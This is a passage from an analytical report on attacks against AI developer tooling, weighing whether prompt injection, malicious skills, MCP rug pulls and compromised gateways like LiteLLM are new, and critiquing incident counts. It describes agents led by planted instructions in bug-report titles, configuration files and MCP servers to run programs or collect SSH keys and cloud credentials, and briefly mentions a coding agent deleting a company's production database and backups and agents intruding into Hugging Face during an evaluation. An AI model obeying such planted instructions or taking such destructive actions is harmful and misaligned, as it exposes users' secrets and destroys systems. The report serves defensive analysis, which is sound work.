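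The economic explanation is still plausible, because a stolen publishing token is much more reliable for an attacker than a prompt. In the Nx attack, the AI search worked less than a quarter of the time by one count. However, the explanation applies mainly to attacks that need expertise and calculation, and a prompt injection can be a single sentence in a bug report. In tests on a copy of Cline's project, Claude followed the instruction in the malicious title every time, and Codex ran the program named in a planted instruction file in over 90% of attempts. If prompt injection becomes that reliable against real targets, attackers who prefer easy methods will have a reason to use it.

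### Can prose act as code?

Conventional software has a counterpart to each of the three reasons people usually give for calling the attacks new: ordinary text can now act as code, agents have broad permissions and use them without review, and AI tools gather many credentials in one place.

Yang and colleagues offer support to both sides of this debate. They describe the risks of AI infrastructure as "often mundane in mechanism", and their examples include missing passwords and leaked keys. But they also say that attacks through an MCP server's tool descriptions have "no analogue in traditional software".

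In a partial analogue, the Nx attacker put commands in the title of a pull request, and an automatic check ran them. Programmers call this command injection, and they know how to prevent it by passing the title along strictly as data, so that it can't run as a command.

Language models have no protection against injected instructions as reliable as the defenses against ordinary command injection. A model processes both its instructions and the bug report as text, and has to determine which parts to follow. A developer can tell it to ignore instructions in bug reports, but cannot be certain that it always will. This probably explains why Cline removed its bot instead of rewording the prompt.

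Phishing is also partly similar, since it too works by getting its target to follow malicious instructions. A company's employees may be easier to fool than its AI agent. But an attacker can often test a prompt beforehand on the same model that the victim uses, just as they can test an exploit on a copy of ordinary software. They usually cannot practise on the employee they plan to deceive.

Some of the attacks that Yang and colleagues call unprecedented resemble earlier ones. Their examples include "rug pulls", in which an MCP server changes after a user has approved it. The event-stream attacker did this with a code library in 2018. With MCP, though, an attacker can redirect the agent by changing the description without changing the code.

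### Permissions and stores of credentials

Broad permissions are weaker evidence that these attacks are new, because build pipelines have had them for years. Pipelines run code automatically and often hold the credentials for publishing it. The pipeline for Coinbase's agentkit had permission to change anything in the project when it ran the malicious add-on. An editor extension on a developer's laptop can read the same files as an unrestricted coding agent.

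Agents use their permissions more flexibly than build scripts, which follow the steps their authors wrote. An agent chooses its next action partly from what it has just read. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harmless-looking data can therefore develop into an attack as the agent reasons. They add that agents differ from other AI systems mostly in degree. Broad permissions make prompt injection more dangerous without creating a separate kind of attack.

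In the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, the assistants also acted without human review because the malicious code turned off their approval requests. The Cline bot is a better example of an agent set up to act without review, because its developers chose to let it run shell commands while reading messages from strangers.

The third claim, made by JFrog, is that a single compromised installation of a gateway such as LiteLLM can expose the credentials for every AI service a company uses. JFrog cites a figure that 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. It also says that LiteLLM's inclusion in many other AI packages is "exactly why it was targeted", but gives no evidence about the attackers' reasons.

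Build servers can hold as many keys as a gateway. LiteLLM's own scanning job, for example, had access to more than 230 secrets. Codecov's altered script ran in many companies' pipelines and reached their credentials. Password managers collect even more, though a well-designed one encrypts passwords so that the company storing them cannot read them. A gateway cannot protect its keys in quite the same way, because it has to use them whenever someone sends a request.

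JFrog sells a competing gateway that may be better protected than LiteLLM. But like LiteLLM, it would be an attractive target, because it would send all of a company's AI traffic through one control point.

Agent session records, like build logs, can contain credentials. The tj-actions attacker made pipelines print their credentials in the build logs. Build systems often hide secrets that they recognise, and Cursor tried to remove credentials from its session records, but neither method catches everything. Session records may be harder to clean, because an agent can open a file containing a password that nobody has marked as secret.

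Google also raises the possibility that intruders could use a company's own AI systems to find and copy sensitive data. The attackers behind the Nx malware tried something similar on individual machines, with little success. An assistant with access to a whole company's documents might do better. Intruders can already use a company's internal search engine, but an assistant could also interpret the results and summarize what is worth stealing.

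### Which defences would have worked

If attacks on AI tooling were fundamentally new, defences designed for ordinary software should mostly fail against them. The table gives estimates of how well each defence would have worked if the relevant people had used it. The first four are for any software, and the last two are specific to agents.

| Incident | Pinned versions | Delayed updates | Short-lived credentials | Provenance checks | Limits on agents | Scanning instruction files |
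|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | AI search only | No |
| Malicious skills | No | Rarely | No | No | If the agent ran the command | Often |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Packages only | Packages only | No | No | Perhaps | Settings files only |
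| Cursor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Pinning means staying on one exact version of a program until someone decides to change it. It would have protected people who already had a clean version, provided they also pinned the packages their software installed indirectly. For a GitHub Action, they would have had to pin the commit hash, because the tj-actions and Trivy attackers redirected the version tags. Pinning doesn't protect someone who installs a malicious skill for the first time.

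A company that delays updates installs a new version only after it has been public for some time, such as a week. This works when someone else discovers the problem first, which happened quickly in most of the recent attacks:

| Malicious software | How long it was available |
|---|---|
| XcodeGhost installers | About six months |
| event-stream dependency | 78 days |
| Codecov script | 60 days |
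| Amazon Q extension | About 31 hours as the latest version |
| False Claude Code extension in Cursor | About 11 hours |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours |
| Nx packages | About 4 hours |
| LiteLLM packages, March 2026 | About 2.5 hours |

A week's delay would have worked against all but the first three attacks. This does not prove that attacks on AI tooling are easier to detect, because security companies now watch package registries closely, and some of the recent attackers drew attention to themselves by crashing machines or defacing projects. There may also be quieter attacks from 2026 that nobody has found. The delay would have helped little with skills, because hundreds from one malicious account were still on ClawHub in April, more than two months after VirusTotal named the account.

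Short-lived credentials expire before a thief has much time to use them. SecurityWeek reports that the tj-actions attack used a token stolen about three months earlier, in December 2024. The Cursor attack exposed the same weakness, because credentials in session records mostly from 2025 still worked in the autumn of 2026. With short-lived credentials, LiteLLM would not have had the permanent publishing token that TeamPCP used.

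Temporary tokens might not have stopped the Nx attacker, who could already run the project's publishing pipeline and might have released the packages from there. The TanStack attacker released packages in much the same way during the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, even though the token was temporary. Whether a temporary token would have stopped the Amazon Q attacker depends on how long the attacker had the GitHub token before using it.

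Provenance checks would have exposed the malicious Nx packages, which lacked the usual signed record of origin. LiteLLM and Cline are marked "perhaps" because a missing record is suspicious only if earlier releases had one. In Cursor's case, comparing the stored extension with the publisher's original would have revealed the replacement. A customer discovered the Codecov attack in a similar way, by noticing that the script did not match its published checksum.

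These checks would also have helped with some older attacks. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* notes that the malicious dependency's published file contained code missing from its public source on GitHub. XZ Utils had a similar mismatch, because one part of the backdoor was only in the release archives. However, most of the backdoor was in the public source, disguised as test files. Provenance shows where software came from, but not whether its developers are honest or whether someone has taken over their pipeline.

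Young AI projects can make some of these defences harder to use. Yang and colleagues found that many use irregular version numbers or a "latest" label that moves from one release to another. Security tools often cannot determine whether such a version has a known flaw. The problem comes from immature software rather than from language models, so it may fade as projects adopt ordinary release practices.

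Limits on agents would have helped most at Cline. A bot that sorts bug reports does not need to install software, and without that permission the malicious title would probably have achieved nothing. The principle that a program should have only the access it needs is an old one in security. In the Amazon Q, Nx and Mini Shai-Hulud attacks, the attacker's code was already running with the user's permissions, so limits on agents would have helped only if that code could not switch them off.

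Scanning instruction files is the defence with the least precedent. Simple rules can find an automatic command in a settings file, such as those Mini Shai-Hulud added. But in the tests of skill scanners, such rules missed most harmful instructions written as prose unless a language model also read them. An attacker may have written that prose to mislead the model, so the scanner can itself become a target of prompt injection.

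## What the incident counts and surveys show

Well-known incidents can't show how common attacks on AI tooling are, because people mostly write up attacks that are large or unusual. Several organisations have tried to count more systematically. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts supply chain attacks. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts vulnerabilities. PointGuard AI keeps a public tracker of AI security incidents.

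| Who counted | Period | Unit | Total | Related to AI | Rule for "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Security | June 2024 to early June 2026 | Supply chain campaigns | 59 | At least 14 | Agent tooling, such as an MCP server or configuration file, helped to deliver the attack |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | Vulnerabilities with an official number | 48,164 | 2,130 | A keyword search, then a check by a language model |
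| PointGuard AI | February 5 to October 21, 2026 | "Incidents" | 100 | 100 | Anything involving the security of AI |

Adding these totals would be meaningless because the units differ. Only Phoenix Security's figure comes close to a share of attacks.

### Fourteen campaigns out of 59

Fourteen of 59 is about 24%. Phoenix Security describes five of the 14 campaigns, and all five date from October 2025 or later, which suggests that attackers began using agent tooling recently. But supply chain attacks of all kinds were increasing. The company recorded 14 campaigns in 2025 and 37 between January and June 7, 2026. It acknowledges that it had limited visibility before 2025, so part of the increase may come from better detection.

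In two of the five campaigns, the attackers wrote instructions for a language model to follow. TrapDoor, in May 2026, planted configuration files for Cursor and Claude Code with instructions in invisible characters to run a "security scan" that actually collected the developer's secrets. SANDWORM_MODE, in February, installed a malicious MCP server. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), prompts hidden in the server made AI assistants fetch SSH keys and cloud credentials.

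Both campaigns fail the replacement test, though neither company says how many assistants followed the instructions. Mini Shai-Hulud is also one of the five, and its change to Claude Code's settings passes the test. The figure of 14 therefore includes both attacks that needed a language model and attacks that only used an AI program's settings.

Counting malicious packages instead of campaigns would be more misleading. Phoenix Security indexed 346 packages in May 2026, and 226 of them, about a third of the packages in the two-year index, came from one wave of Mini Shai-Hulud. The index is also only a small selection, with 111 packages for 2025, while Phoenix Security quotes a total of 454,600 new malicious packages that year.

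Campaigns are a better unit, but the company doesn't count them consistently. It lists the AntV wave and the takeover of a maintainer called atool separately in its timeline, but elsewhere describes them as one wave of 323 packages. One of its seven "campaigns" against editor extensions seems to be a set of flaws that the security company OX Security found in four extensions, not an attack.

A few groups also carried out many of the campaigns. Phoenix Security attributes 19 campaigns to TeamPCP and 14 to the Shai-Hulud family of worms. These counts probably overlap, because Mini Shai-Hulud could belong to both. Even so, one group and people who reused its code may account for a large part of the total. If TeamPCP stopped, the total could fall sharply even if other criminals' aims stayed the same.

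Phoenix Security also scanned skills and editor extensions. It flagged 15.6% of about 42,500 skills as risky, compared with 6.9% of about 11,900 extensions. Like the earlier scans of skills, this is weak evidence about attackers, because the rule that skills triggered most often in a closer scan was for running system commands. The skills it rated critical included one for deploying software from a project with 97,000 stars on GitHub. Phoenix Security concludes that popularity doesn't indicate safety, but the critical rating seems at least as likely to be a false alarm.

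### Vulnerability counts depend on who is looking

Girnus and colleagues found that AI-related vulnerabilities increased by 34.6% in 2025, while vulnerabilities of all kinds increased by 17.9%, so AI's share of the total rose from 3.87% to 4.42%.

MCP servers accounted for 95 of the 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities that year, or about 4.5%, and for roughly 0.2% of all vulnerabilities. The count for 2024 was zero, but Anthropic had only released the protocol that November, so there was little to find.

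They define AI broadly. Just over half of the 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities they found for 2018 to 2025 concern graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia's drivers, which people also use for games. Most of these would not count as flaws in AI tooling as this report defines it.

The count includes only flaws that someone has found and reported, so it depends partly on how hard people look. In 2021 the number of AI-related vulnerabilities rose from 194 to 539, largely because Google had audited TensorFlow, its framework for building AI models. Girnus and colleagues call that increase artificial. They also expect more findings in 2026 because Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and new categories at the contest usually lead to a surge in reports.

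They still conclude from the growing number of flaws in AI applications that "attackers are following AI adoption into production", although the numbers are better evidence that researchers are doing so.

Attackers use some of these flaws. Sophos reports that they exploited one in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its publication in 2026 and targeted the databases holding AI providers' keys. But Phoenix Security found that none of the 59 campaigns it examined had an official vulnerability number during the attack, so a count of vulnerabilities misses most supply chain attacks as they happen.

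### What trackers call an incident

PointGuard AI's tracker includes many events that were not attacks. A rough sort of its 100 entries, based on its short summaries, gives these totals:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws, research and demonstrations | 67 |
| Attacks that people carried out | 17 |
| Accidents and exposed data | 8 |
| AI models or agents that went beyond their limits | 7 |
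| An attack in which AI only helped to write the malware | 1 |

Some entries could go in a different row, but flaws and research would still be the majority. Two of the 17 attack entries seem to describe the same event, the March attack on LiteLLM.

PointGuard AI gives each entry a severity score. One of the higher scores, 8.0, went to an accident in April, when a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The malicious Cline release got 6.8. Both scores may be reasonable measures of damage, but only the Cline entry is evidence about attackers.

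News-based trackers have a different problem, which is that one entry can cover many attacks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in press coverage. Its entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) logs news of Google's September report as a single incident, though the report covered many attacks. The monitor labelled it an incident because criminals had used AI agents to carry out the attacks, most of which were not on AI tooling. These trackers will also record more incidents when journalists write more about AI.

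### Surveys of risk, not attacks

Surveys produce the largest percentages. Sophos cites a survey of security executives by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders, in which 75% had discovered employees using AI tools without approval and 95% doubted they could detect or contain misuse of AI. These answers show that companies have lost track of their AI software, but a company can have unapproved tools for years without anyone attacking them.

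Two figures in Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) also describe what employees do. The report found that high-risk prompts to AI services, which might contain confidential data that an employee should not have shared, had doubled in a year, and that the average organisation used ten AI applications a month.

Whether most companies have had an "AI agent incident" depends on how a survey defines the term. A broad definition would include the deletion of PocketOS's database, although nobody attacked the company. To measure attacks, researchers would have to ask companies whether an outsider had broken into an agent or used one without permission during a set period. They would also have to ask the same question about ordinary software, since a high figure for agents means little if the figure for web browsers is just as high.

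Check Point's account of a campaign called Bissa Scanner is better evidence of what thieves want. Criminals collected credentials from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally left exposed online, and credentials for AI accounts were the most common type stolen. The thieves may have been looking for AI credentials, or these may have been the most common kind in those files. Comparing what the thieves took with what they left behind would help show which.

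Most of these organisations also sell products that protect AI or developer software. This gives them a reason to define AI incidents broadly and publish the largest figure available, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

### Where AI tooling disappears among all intrusions

General reports on cybercrime cover far more cases. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the company's annual study of data breaches. The study covered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, and 48% involved a third party such as a supplier.

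Other reports give different proportions because they cover different victims:

- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, attributed 60% of intrusions to phishing, 21% to exploited flaws, 10% to botnets and 8% to malicious applications in the year to June 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*).
- Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which Sophos cites, found that voice phishing was the second most common way in, at 11%, while email phishing had fallen to 6%.
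- CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* counted nine significant incidents at the EU institutions it protects. Seven began with an exploited flaw.

These figures sort intrusions by how the attacker got in, so none of them gives the share that involved AI tooling. The March theft from LiteLLM's users could count as a supply chain compromise, and a later break-in using their keys could count as the use of stolen credentials. The reports show that ordinary methods account for most intrusions, whatever software the attackers hit, but they cannot show that attacks on AI tooling are rare.

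Verizon's report also came too early to cover most of the 2026 incidents. Verizon says it used data from 2025, before Mini Shai-Hulud and the attacks on LiteLLM.

Some news coverage made the report sound mainly about AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* said AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches, but Verizon's figure covers all breaches that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Even if the headline had been right, it would have been about attackers using AI, not about attacks on AI tools.

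### The share of attacks and the share of software

To find out whether attackers favour AI tooling, one would need to compare two shares:

share ratio = AI tooling's share of attacks ÷ AI tooling's share of comparable software in use

If AI tooling makes up 10% of comparable software and receives 10% of the attacks, the ratio of its attack share to its software share is 1, and attackers are hitting it about as often as its size would predict. A ratio above 1 means they hit it more often than that. If there were a trend, the ratio would rise over time.

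In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The totals for comparable software include AI tooling.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Installations of comparable software | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Installations of AI tooling | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| AI tooling's share of software | 5% | 10% |
| Attacks on comparable software | 200 | 400 |
| Attacks on AI tooling | 10 | 40 |
| AI tooling's share of attacks | 5% | 10% |
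| Share ratio | 1 | 1 |

Attacks on AI tooling quadrupled, but total attacks doubled and so did AI tooling's share of software, which together explain the whole increase. If the total had stayed at 200 in Year 2, the same 40 attacks on AI tooling would have been 20% of all attacks, and the ratio of that share to AI tooling's share of software would have risen to 2.

The result depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Counting installations treats an AI gateway as equal to an extension that changes an editor's colours, although the gateway holds far more credentials. Suppose AI tooling makes up 10% of installations, holds 20% of the valuable credentials and receives 20% of the attacks (these numbers are also invented). Its share of attacks is then twice its share of installations, but equal to its share of credentials. In that case attackers would be targeting credentials and would have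 no special interest in AI.

A fair comparison would match AI tools with ordinary programs of similar age, popularity and access to credentials. For example, it could match gateways with build servers, and skill stores with other young marketplaces.

A marketplace's age matters because new ones often have weak checks. Phoenix Security cites ReversingLabs figures showing that malware fell by 43% on PyPI and by 60% on NuGet, another package registry, after both tightened their security. Phoenix Security thinks attackers moved elsewhere. If some of them moved to skill stores because publishing there was easy, the ratio for AI tooling would rise even though AI had nothing to do with their choice.

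None of the counts above includes a suitable figure for software in use. Phoenix Security's 24% would be 2.4 times AI tooling's share of comparable software if that share were 10%, but equal to it if the share were 24%.

Another possible denominator is the share of developers' machines that have an AI assistant. Estimates of that share among victims of the Nx malware in August 2025 ranged from a third to a half, which would put the ratio between about 0.5 and 0.7. This measure counts machines rather than software, and Nx's victims may not be typical developers. But it is relevant to malware that changes an assistant's settings, since the change only works where the assistant is installed. The plausible ratios vary so widely that we can't tell from Phoenix Security's figure whether attackers favour AI tooling.

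Growth rates are also hard to interpret. Girnus and colleagues counted 74 vulnerabilities in AI agents and similar systems in 2024 and 263 in 2025, an increase of 255%. Sophos cites an estimate by the security company BeyondTrust that the number of active agents in companies grew by 467% in a year. If both figures described the same agents over the same period, vulnerabilities per agent would have fallen.

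### Which cases belong in the count

The ratio also needs a consistent rule for the attacks. A reasonable one is to count a campaign once if someone attacked a real system without permission, and either broke into AI tooling or used the victim's AI tooling to carry out the attack. This rule leaves out several events that other counts include:

| Case | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | No | Nobody attacked the company |
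| A fake download page for Claude spreads malware | No | AI is only the lure |
| A malicious version of Nx Console steals Anthropic keys along with many others | No | Nx Console is an ordinary extension, and the malware took every kind of key |
| Mini Shai-Hulud changes Claude Code's settings | Yes, once per campaign | The worm used AI tooling to restart itself, however many packages it infected |
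| Meta's account-recovery chatbot hands over Instagram accounts | Yes | The attackers went through an AI agent |

Sophos uses a broader rule. One of its main findings is that supply chain attacks are "specifically targeting AI development infrastructure". In its summary, Sophos supports this with the Nx Console attack, fake Claude download pages and a campaign that used shared ChatGPT conversations to spread malware. None of these would count under the narrower rule. SANDWORM_MODE, which Sophos describes later in its report, is a much better example.

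The Instagram case is unusual for the number of people harmed through an AI agent. PointGuard AI reported in June 2026 that attackers had taken over up to 20,225 accounts by asking the chatbot to link their own email addresses to them, which it did without checking who owned the accounts. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would have worked just as well, so it isn't clear that the attackers needed to fool a language model.

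The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fits the rule, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, so a ratio meant to show what criminals choose should exclude it. Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the intrusion from attacks on agents.

### Google's warning and the few documented attacks on agents

In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that AI-assisted coding tools had become a primary target. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one reason was that companies' rapid adoption of language models had increased the amount of open-source software made for AI, such as MCP servers. Another was that AI assistants had sped up programming, which had probably led developers to check other people's packages less carefully.

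Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that attackers prefer AI tooling. More AI software would mean more attacks on it even if the share ratio stayed at 1. Less careful checking makes every package a better target, including packages unrelated to AI.

Pustozerova and colleagues seem to contradict Google. They write that research on the security of AI and AI agents has produced "relatively few documented operational incidents", although they open the paper by saying that attackers increasingly target agents. The disagreement is partly due to different definitions. The paper mainly covers attacks that manipulate a model or agent, such as prompt injection, while Google includes attacks on the packages and credentials around the model. Those are much more common, so attackers can compromise a lot of AI tooling even if they rarely fool an agent.

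Google's next report, published in November, was mostly about criminals using AI. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed. It then wrote an exploit and ran it, without a person directing each step. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google didn't say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

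In May, Sophos found about a dozen AI agents writing malware on a customer's network and testing it against security products. The agents had produced nearly 80 modules, and the intruder later deployed ransomware. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system.

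None of this counts as an attack on AI tooling, but it affects how to read the totals. If AI helps criminals attack all software more often, attacks on AI tooling will increase too, as in Year 2 of the invented example. Google found 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers were still mostly exploiting known problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

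Documented attacks on agents may also be few because victims record them as something else. A victim of LLMjacking might reasonably report a cloud breach, even if the thief only wanted its AI models. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the victims in Google's cases included financial, retail and transport companies as well as technology companies. Many of them would therefore not appear in a list of attacks on AI developers.

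When someone fools an agent, the evidence may not last. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually. There is also no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but amendments have postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, and most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.
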